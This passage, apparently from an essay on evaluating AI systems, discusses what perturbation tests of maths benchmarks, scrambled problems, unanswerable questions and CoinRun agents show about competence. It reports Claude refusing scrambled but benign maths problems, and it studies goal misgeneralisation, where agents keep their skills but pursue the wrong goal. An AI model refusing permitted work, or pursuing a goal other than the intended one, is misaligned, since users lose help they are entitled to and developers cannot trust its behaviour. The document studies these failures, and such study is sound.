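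Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. For most of them, the score on the original questions was toward the upper end of their scores on the 50 new sets. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied from set to set. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

The researchers then made some questions longer by adding steps, and the scores fell further. That drop is weak evidence of shortcuts, since longer problems are harder for anyone. In another version, they added an irrelevant detail. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered scores by up to 65%.

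Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. Many readers took this hypothesis as a finding that language models can't reason.

The variation between sets is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Gemma 2 9B averaged about 79% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. A model with a 79% chance of getting each question right, whatever the names and numbers, would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points on sets of 100 questions. The models always chose their most likely next word, so the changed details must have affected whether some answers were right. But a gap of 12 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets is not surprising.

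### The 2026 re-evaluation

The drop from the original questions to the variants needs a proper test. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the original models. They left out the four OpenAI models, which are not open, and one other that they could not get to run. They did not study the longer questions or the irrelevant details.

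They used a mixed model, a statistical model that separates the effect of interest from differences between individual questions. For each language model, they fitted

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b × variant + u(question).

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a rewritten one, so b measures the effect of rewriting. The term u adjusts for the difficulty of each of the 100 questions and is shared by the original and its 50 variants. The model assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve around zero. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, this was 0.23, so changing the details of a question cut the odds of a correct answer to 23% of their original value.

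Długosz and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of each estimate. They resampled whole questions with all their variants and refitted the model 2,000 times. The table gives the results for six of the 20 models.

| Model | Originals | Variants | p | p after Holm correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 |
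| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.0% | 69.9% | 0.078 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 90.0% | 87.6% | 0.378 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 33.0% | 35.5% | 0.511 | 1.000 |

Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change when considered individually, and only phi-2 did after the Holm correction.

The other drops may still be real. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. The models answered the same questions and probably learned from much of the same text, so their results are not independent. Still, noise specific to each model would not push nearly all of them in the same direction. The test also had limited power because its 5,000 variants came from only 100 original questions, each answered once, and adding more variants can't fix that. Mathstral lost 6.9 points with a p-value just below the 0.05 threshold,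 while Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points with a p-value just above it.

#### Larger numbers

A drop that is too large to be chance can still come from harder questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to those of the original questions and reported no significant increase in the size of the numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the two sets and found larger numbers in the variants. The maximum gap between the two cumulative distributions was 12 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Large numbers are harder to multiply than small ones, even when a model picks the right ones to multiply.

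They measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. A question containing 8, 40 and 500 gets about 0.9 + 1.6 + 2.7 = 5.2. They then added this measure, γ, to the mixed model:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b × variant + c × γ + u(question).

Now b estimates the effect of rewriting a question when the size of its numbers stays the same. For four of the eight models with significant drops, this effect was no longer significant.

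An effect can lose significance without disappearing, so this result does not show that larger numbers explain half of the remaining cases, as is often claimed. For Gemma-2B, the odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, while its p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59. On the logarithmic scale that the statistical model uses, the correction removed about a fifth to a half of the estimated effect in the four models. Larger numbers therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. The measure is also crude, since it ignores fractions and the kind of calculation required.

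#### Different ways of answering

Długosz and colleagues also changed the worked examples shown to the eight models before each question. In two of the new formats, the models wrote a short Python program and the computer did the arithmetic. With the original format, phi-2 had scored 20.3 points lower on the variants than on the original questions, but with the simpler Python format it scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the variants. This suggests that phi-2 could often work out how to solve the variants but made mistakes in the calculations. It also left many questions blank in the original format but not in the others, so arithmetic may not have been its only problem.

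Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral are better candidates for memorisation. Their drops remained significant after the correction for larger numbers, but were not significant in any of the four new formats. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for these two models other than patterns learned from the training data. Three of the other six models also showed no significant drop in any of the new formats.

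The re-evaluation gives good reason to reject a single explanation for all the drops. It doesn't show that the models can reason, and it is weak evidence about current models, because the ones Długosz and colleagues tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were already old. Some of the scores they measured also differed from the published ones, by up to 22 points on the original questions. Different model versions may explain part of this. Copying errors may explain some of the rest, because the published comparison lists five models with exactly the same earlier score on the variants as a differently trained version of the same model.

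### Newer models on altered questions

Newer models' scores drop little when only the names and numbers in a question change. Singh and colleagues ran 14 recent models on GSM-Symbolic, with at least five attempts per question. GPT-5 at its default setting lost 1.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9 and Llama 4 Maverick lost 3.5. But GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024, so some of these models may have been trained on its questions.

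Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, published the paired counts for Claude Haiku 4.5. On 1,000 pairs of original and modified questions, the model scored 97.9% and 96.6% when it reasoned in words. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the modified version in five. If the pairs were independent, McNemar's test would give p = 0.01. But they came from just 100 original questions, or about ten pairs for each. Two of the wrong answers, for example, were to versions of the same question about corn and cannoli. The evidence for a drop is therefore weaker than 0.01 suggests, and a real drop of 1.3 points would in any case be small. (Kutakh reports p = 0.096, but that figure tests whether three methods of prompting the model differed.)

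Singh and colleagues found larger drops on their own variants, which change the story as well as the details but keep the answer. On questions rewritten from GSM-Symbolic, GPT-5 lost 7.6 points. Part of this drop may come from how they selected the questions. They first tried each variant on three other models. If all three got it right or all three got it wrong, they kept it only if its similarity to the original was within a certain range. This tends to remove easy questions. With a moderate filter, the relative drops on the two sets that combined several kinds of change were mostly between 7% and 19%. The average was about 28% with the strictest filter, which removed every question on which the three models agreed. People checked that the published questions made sense, but this doesn't correct for the selection.

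#### Scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambles the text of problems from a difficult American school competition in 13 ways while keeping the mathematics the same. These include inserting "not not" before words, reversing the order of the words, alternating the words of two different problems, and writing the text back and forth across a grid. The model receives instructions for undoing every change except "not not", which needs no explanation. Each commercial model had eight attempts per problem, and each open model had 16.

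| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Gemini's low average doesn't show its weakness on text that runs up and down the columns of the grid. On one year's problems, it scored 65% with this layout and 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows.

Golikov and colleagues found that Claude's drop, which looks like that of the weakest open models, came from refusals. Claude refused most of the prompts in which individual characters had been rearranged. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is still a failure for someone who needs the answer, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have solved the problem. A tester should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

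The drops in the open models' scores also reflect several problems. A model has to decode the text before it can solve the problem, and Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models may have reached that limit while still decoding. A person with pen and paper can easily undo the changes, but this may be harder for a model that receives text in chunks of several letters.

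#### Questions with no answer

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tested four older models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini) on 4,473 variants of the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. Most variants had the same correct answer as the original question. The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled rewording, typing errors, new layouts and irrelevant sentences well. All four did worse when the question came with conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the problem.

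Another 389 variants had no correct answer, so the models should have pointed out the problem instead of giving a number. The table shows how often they did.

| Why the question has no answer | Share recognised, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It cites made-up evidence | 78–90% |
| The value can't be known yet | 36–74% |
| It refers to something made up | 33–67% |
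| Its premise is impossible | 7–47% |

Impossible premises, such as someone giving away more apples than they have, harmed performance the most. Three of the models detected them only 7% or 8% of the time, while Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary questions, detected them 47% of the time. The others usually did the arithmetic and gave a number.

These failures also distort the study's overall results. Golsefid graded most changes from level 1 to level 5 by severity and put the impossible premises at level 5. The average score of o4-mini fell from 98% on the original questions to 65% at level 5. Much of that fall came from the impossible premises. The model handled even the most severe rewording and noise well, so the average makes it look more sensitive to those changes than it was.

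The rates for unanswerable questions are less certain than the others. Each type averaged only about 78 questions, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, graded the responses. Golsefid did not check its grades against human judgments. The prompt also asked for a final number, which may have discouraged models from objecting. But with the same prompt, they noticed missing information more than nine times out of ten.

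## What a failed test shows

Suppose a tester moves the delivery robot's drop-off point, and parcels then fail to arrive too often for chance to explain. The failures have at least five possible explanations, and only some of them mean that the robot never learned to deliver parcels.

| Explanation | What may have happened | Follow-up, and the result it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The robot replays its twelve moves | Put the drop-off point back and shift the start: parcels land off target by the same amount |
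| Missing skill | The robot can't steer in a part of the floor where it never trained | Give it a little practice there: it improves no faster than an untrained robot |
| Wrong goal | The robot navigates well, but to the old square | Start it from many squares and record where it leaves the parcels: always the old square |
| Obstacle unrelated to the skill | The camera can't make out the new drop-off point in the shade | Light the spot: deliveries resume |
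| Faulty variant | The scoring program still checks the old square | Have a person make the delivery: the program marks it as a failure |

A shortcut and a wrong goal both work only in the training conditions, but a robot with a wrong goal can still cope with a new starting point, while a robot that learned a shortcut can't.

It makes sense to check the variant first, because the other follow-ups are wasted effort if the task was impossible or the scoring was wrong. If the variant is sound, the failure may have more than one cause. The robot arms that kept fetching the usual object when given a new instruction may have ignored the instruction, failed to recognise the new object, or both.

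Wrong answers alone rarely show why a model failed. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes language models that could perform two operations separately or in consecutive steps, but often failed to do both in one reply. If a model had left out one operation, its output should have matched the result of the other. In tasks with digits, at most 12.0% of outputs matched one operation alone and at most 4.6% matched the other, and most matched neither. In tasks that edited records, the earlier edit survived in 60.3% to 71.5% of outputs and the later one in 10.1% to 30.2%, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. They concluded that the errors pointed to no common cause, and turned to experiments that changed the layout and other conditions. For models that handle images, *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) breaks a failed task into the smaller tasks it depends on to find which of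 them caused the failure.

### The moved coin

The best-known demonstration of an agent learning the wrong goal uses CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from the left of a level to a coin at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in that position, then put it somewhere else in each level. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

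The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The reward was correct, since the agents received it only for touching the coin. But in training, touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together, so the reward was the same whichever goal an agent pursued.

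Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* at the company Aligned AI. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with a moved coin, only slightly more often than a policy that chose at random between three ways of moving right, which got it in 55.50%. Many coins lie on the way to the end, so a character often hits one by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's 3.63-point advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also note that their rates differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, so the rates depend on the set-up.

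Making the coin invisible gives a better baseline, because the agent keeps all its skills and loses only the sight of the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained ten agents and tested each on 1,000 levels. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward whether or not they could see it, so they were evidently hitting it by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than a policy blind to it would have, so seeing the coin may have slightly affected its behavior.

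#### Varying the coin's position in training

Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and randomizing it in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of every training level. Their agents collected the coin wherever it was.

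The experiment with the rightmost 20% is the stronger evidence that an agent learned to seek the coin, because its agents had never seen a coin in the left or middle of a level. In the other experiment, the agents had used 2% of their training levels to practice exactly what the test required.

A training score would not have revealed the problem. At Armstrong and colleagues' rate, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41% of the levels where it has moved. If the coin has moved in 2% of training levels, the agent misses it in fewer than 1% of all training levels.

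Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour than the right one in a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α in average reward. If α is no greater than ε, training that stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible average may stop at this policy.

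The theorem shows only that this can happen, not how often it does. The researchers suggest training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the goal will then meet more and more levels where doing so lowers its reward. In their mazes, existing methods of this kind gave better protection than ordinary training on random levels, but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

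### Telling lost skill from a wrong goal

A single success score doesn't show whether an agent has lost its skill or is using it for the wrong purpose. The invented figures below describe two agents that each play 100 levels with the coin moved.

| Outcome | Agent with a wrong goal | Agent that lost its skill |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 59 | 59 |
| Misses the coin but reaches the end | 38 | 3 |
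| Dies or gets stuck | 3 | 38 |

Both agents have a success rate of 59%, but they need different remedies. The second measurement shows this by recording whether an agent that missed the coin still reached the end of the level. Varying the coin's position in training might help the agent with the wrong goal, while the other agent needs to learn to survive.

Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents on levels like those in training, but counted missed coins on levels with a moved coin. It would be better to record all three outcomes on the altered levels too, in case moving the coin also damages the agent's skill. Even then, touching the coin ends the level, so a run that ends halfway doesn't show whether the agent could have survived the rest.

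Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and it learned to do this by following a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still navigated every obstacle, but it followed the partner and collected repeated penalties. It did much worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties. An agent that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal can therefore do more damage than one that loses the skill.

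Gopher, a much older language model with 280 billion parameters, made a similar mistake. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher could also handle expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6 before giving the right answer, as though it had to ask at least one question first.

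#### Which wrong goal?

An agent that runs past the coin could have any of several goals, such as moving right or reaching the wall at the end of every level. To tell these two apart, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and kept moving right in all of them, so it was not seeking the wall.

A tester who inferred the agent's goal from its reward predictions would have got it wrong. The training method uses a second network output, called the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

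Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for whether a failed run is goal-directed. Let τ be the route the agent took. They calculate p_agt(τ), the probability of that route averaged over agents with different goals, and p_dev(τ), its probability averaged over simple rules that react only to what is directly ahead. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low and

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

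They tried this on routes from hand-made policies in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. One policy went efficiently to where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability above 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. Another wandered at random until it met a memorised route, and the method gave it a probability of 7%. The first policy corresponds to the delivery robot that heads for a fixed square, and the second to a robot lost off its usual path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so testers there have to rely on experiments like the one with the wall.

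Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent's preferences in new situations can be quite orderly. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents had two different goals, one after the other. The researchers then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for 276 different pairs and 100 mazes per pair. They gave every object a score s and assumed that

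probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If one object scores one point higher than another, the agent chooses it 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Agents often kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, so an agent's latest goal alone is not enough to predict what it will do.

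Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Whether this is a failure depends on what the developer wanted, which is a good reason to write the claim down before the test.

#### Is the intended skill still there?

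An agent can have a coherent wrong goal and also be unable to achieve the right one. Shah and colleagues therefore reserve the term "goal misgeneralisation" for agents that could do the intended task in the new conditions. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it can be made to do the task well with much less tuning than learning it from scratch would take.

Armstrong and colleagues used software to examine an agent's unrewarded play on altered levels and propose two possible goals, reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could then choose the coin as the intended goal. The agent had originally trained for 200 million steps. After another 100,000 steps of training toward the coin, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. This much improvement from so little extra training suggests that the agent already had much of the skill. But it still missed the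 coin in 28.30% of levels, and the software is proprietary, which makes the result harder to check.

### Competence and performance

The distinction between what a system can do and what it does on a given occasion comes from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of a language "competence" and their use of it "performance". Fluent English speakers sometimes say "swimmed", and most people lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar, but they get distracted or can't hold enough of the sentence in memory.

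Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that AI researchers should distinguish performance from competence, as psychologists do with infants and animals. Babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect objects to fall. They seem to drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

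Removing an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested can also help confirm that the skill is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, named Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he didn't need to speak, his failure strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

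Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt the terms "performance" and "competence" to language models without assuming that a model knows things as a person does. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers readily point out when a model succeeds for the wrong reasons but seldom ask whether it fails for the wrong reasons. They call the habit of treating every failure as incapacity "auxiliary oversight", and describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail.

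#### Demands that are not part of the skill

A test may require something besides the skill it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, tested whether language models can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better and checked which one the models gave a higher probability. The probabilities often picked out the grammatical sentence more reliably than the answers did. A model can evidently track grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

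When a test gives only a single pass-or-fail score, output format can hide a skill in the same way. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) scores the meaning of a reply separately from its language. On one task, the models got the meaning right 92.5% of the time but often failed to express it properly in the required language, especially Chinese.

A failure to perceive the input can also look like a failure to reason. Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model may receive the word as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters. In that case, the mistake is weak evidence about whether the model can count.

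Refusals also need to be counted separately, as Claude's refusals of scrambled mathematics problems showed. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) gives each failed attempt one label from a fixed set, including a label for declining the task or returning an empty answer. Failures of this type were frequent for all three models analysed, and they made up a larger share of GPT-5.2's failures than of the other two models'.

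#### Too little computation, and interference

A model may also need more steps than the test allows. A language model that has to answer immediately can do only a limited amount of computation, too little for many problems. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation, so the same model can fail when it has little room to reason and succeed when it has more.

The least familiar obstacle is interference inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf cite networks that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. One had already formed a general method, but its score on new sums rose only after further training removed memorised answers that were still affecting its output. A tester could not have discovered this from the network's mistakes, so Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

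### Fair comparisons with people

Researchers often judge a failure by whether people fail in the same way. That works only if people and machines face similar obstacles. In the Atari study, for instance, people could keep learning during the test, but the agents could not.

Firestone suggests three ways to make such comparisons fairer, all with examples from image recognition:

- **Give the machine a human limitation.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a network mistake a cat for a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks, they needed changes that looked dog-like to people as well. People who saw the altered cat briefly tended to call it a dog.
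- **Give people a machine's limitation.** Some networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list and can't say "none of these". When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each.** People recognise an object from a small piece of a picture until the piece shrinks past some point, and then suddenly fail. Networks seemed to get worse gradually, but the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit networks, the networks failed suddenly too.

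People and models can also receive different instructions and practice before a test. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

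Some differences between people and networks remain after the usual obstacles are removed. Firestone describes a study in which nine image networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same and scored at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. There were only two possible answers and the shapes were plain, so these obstacles don't seem to explain the result. Firestone concludes that the networks, which are now old, really lacked the ability.

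### The case against excuses

There is also a good argument that failing under changed conditions counts against having the skill. People say that someone can do long division because they can divide numbers nobody has picked in advance. If they couldn't do it whenever the numbers were printed in blue, people would start to doubt that they could do long division. Almost any failure can also be blamed on less than ideal conditions, so someone determined to defend a model would never have to admit that it lacks a skill.

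van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give examples that are hard to excuse. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The rule for decoding was the same. People also misread unlikely sentences, but a gap this large suggests that the model was partly guessing what the message would say. Newer reasoning models do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them. Other models could define an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to apply it in ways that no person who knew the definition would.

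Millière and Rathkopf would not count every success as competence either. They say that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it could not handle a new sum. On their view, competence depends on how general and flexible the method is. A perturbation test measures this, so at least some of the failures it finds must be evidence about competence.

### When an excuse is legitimate

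A reasonable rule is to accept an excuse for a failed test only if it predicts, before the next test, which change will restore success. "The model may have been confused by the format" is too vague to meet this rule. A more specific excuse is that the model can count letters but can't see them inside a chunk. This predicts that the model will count correctly when spaces separate the letters, so the excuse should be rejected if the model still miscounts.

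The change that restores success must still require the agent to use the skill being tested. Telling a model the answer would restore success even if it lacked the skill. Lampinen's prompts are a borderline case, because worked examples can teach the skill as well as explain what the tester wants. But a handful of examples is unlikely to teach a model the grammar of nested clauses, so the improvement is fairly good evidence that the models already knew it. A tester could check this by trying the same prompt on a model known to be poor at grammar.

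A dispute about analogies shows how to apply the rule. Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly.

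This explanation is worth taking seriously because it can be tested. If it is right, the models should do better when they can run a short program to find each letter's position, since the program does the counting and the model only has to work out the analogy. They should also do badly when asked only for the position of a letter in the shuffled alphabet. If they find the positions easily but still fail the puzzles, counting was not the obstacle.

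The same reasoning applies to the Atari agents that failed when their boxer turned red. If they failed because the boxer was too faint in their greyscale image, a different red that converts to the original shade of grey should restore their scores.

Sometimes a predicted remedy works only in part. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the taxi model's internal signal for its position, the model completed more rides. This supports their view that it had lost track of its position, but leaves most of the failures unexplained. In *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, giving models software tools changed the mix of failures. But solutions that were wrong as a whole, even though each part was sound, remained a leading type of failure for all three models, so a lack of calculating power can't have been the only problem.

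An agent that fails a test for a legitimate reason may still be competent at the task, but the failure shows how it performs under those conditions. If a robot fails at dusk because its camera blurs, and its owner can't improve the light, the failure counts in full against using it in the evening.

When an excuse fails, its defender can propose another, but the new one needs its own prediction and test. Testers should report the number of failed excuses along with the one that worked, because someone who tries twenty changes may find one that helps by luck. If the tester removes the plausible obstacles and the agent still fails, the tester can reasonably conclude that the agent lacks the skill, as researchers did with Nim.

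## What a passed test shows

Suppose a tester moves the delivery robot's start and drop-off point 300 times, and the robot passes by delivering every parcel. The robot can't be replaying its twelve moves, because that route is right for only 16 of the 9,900 possible pairs of start and drop-off point. Any further conclusion depends on how the tester chose the 300 deliveries.

### Three hundred passes and no failures

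If an agent fails on a randomly chosen variant with probability p, its chance of passing n independent variants is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. An agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so if an agent passes all 300 variants, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. After n passes and no failures, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3 ÷ n.

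| Independent results | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 passes, no failures | 9.5% |
| 300 passes, no failures | 1.0% |
| 299 passes, one failure | 1.6% |
| 3,000 passes, no failures | 0.1% |

A robot that cannot deliver to one particular square of the floor fails on 99 of the 9,900 pairs, or 1%. It would still complete all 300 deliveries in a random test about one time in twenty.

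The calculation requires random, independent variants. If the 300 variants came from 30 tasks, and variants of the same task always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 30 independent results and the limit would be close to 10%. The calculation does not apply to variants that the tester picked by hand, because they are not random, or to variants that the developer has already used to find and fix failures, because they are no longer held out.

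The limit also applies only to the range of conditions the tester sampled from. If none of the 300 deliveries included a trolley in the robot's way, a robot that drives into trolleys would have passed them all. Running more deliveries without trolleys would not reveal the fault.

### Memorising a million variants

Repeated success also makes memorisation less plausible, especially when the tester draws from many possible situations. Twenty features with two possible values each give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. An agent that had stored the right response to 10,000 of them would recognise about three of 300 random test situations and would have to guess in the rest.

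But a large number of combinations makes memorisation implausible only if they require many different correct responses. If all twenty features are like the carpet's colour and the parcel's contents, the same route is right in all 1,048,576 cases, and the robot that replays twelve moves passes every one.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a more general objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of every sensible conversation up to some length. The machine would pass any conversational test up to that length, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence. By the same reasoning, no number of passed tests can logically rule out that an agent is looking up its answers in a table that happens to contain them all.

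The objection is correct, but it doesn't make a lookup table a likely explanation. A trained agent could fill in the table only from its training. If training covered less than 1% of the combinations, an agent that only stored what it encountered would have less than 1% of the table.

It also matters how many situations each entry covers. For the delivery floor, a table could list a route for each of the 9,900 pairs. It could instead list 360 routes, one for each combination of distance across and distance up. Or it could have only nine entries, based on whether the drop-off point is to the left, to the right or level, and whether it is above, below or level. Eight of these entries are moves and the ninth is "leave the parcel". The nine-entry table delivers every parcel on an empty floor, and following it amounts to comparing two positions and moving toward the drop-off point. On that floor,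 at least, a robot following it seems to lack nothing that a competent robot has.

### A theorem about agents that adapt to every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent which does well under a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it predicts what happens when someone intervenes. For example, a falling barometer and rain go together, but a causal model of the weather would predict that pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. Records of readings and rainfall alone generally aren't enough to tell which way the influence runs.

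In the theorem's setting, an agent observes some facts about its environment and makes one decision. It then receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the environment. The shifts are "local interventions", which change one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value, moving an object a set distance, or swapping yes and no. A shift can also be a mixture, which applies one intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The agent has a policy for each shift, as if someone had told it what had changed.

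The regret of a policy is the average utility of the best possible policy minus its own:

δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy].

Bounded regret means that this shortfall never exceeds some limit under any of the shifts.

#### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

The proof works by finding the exact point at which the agent switches decisions. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 6 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Leaving it at home is better when the chance of rain is below 40%, since 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6.

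An outsider who doesn't know how often it rains can find out by watching this agent. The outsider makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p, and an agent with no regret starts carrying the umbrella when this reaches 40%. If the agent switches at q = 0.25, then 0.25 + 0.75p = 0.4, so p = 0.2. The agent could switch at the right point only if its choices somehow reflected the natural 20% chance of rain.

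The outsider can then hold the barometer at "low", hide it from the agent, and repeat the procedure. If the agent still switches at q = 0.25, the barometer has no effect on the rain. If it switches at any other value, the barometer does. Richens and Everitt give an algorithm that uses such queries to recover the causal connections and probabilities for everything that affects the utility.

If the agent has a little regret, the recovered model is approximate. An umbrella agent allowed a regret of up to 0.5 can switch anywhere between a 35% and a 45% chance of rain. Switching at q = 0.25 then shows only that p is between about 13% and 27%. Halving the permitted regret halves the width of this range. In the theorem, too, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the recovered model may miss weak causal connections. Conversely, a good approximate causal model is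 enough to find policies with low regret.

Here, "learned" means only that the agent's policies contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model, which need not exist as a separate part of the network. A table of the best decision under every shift would also satisfy the theorem. So the theorem doesn't refute Block, but it does show that a table that complete would contain a causal model of the environment.

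#### Why a test suite doesn't meet the conditions

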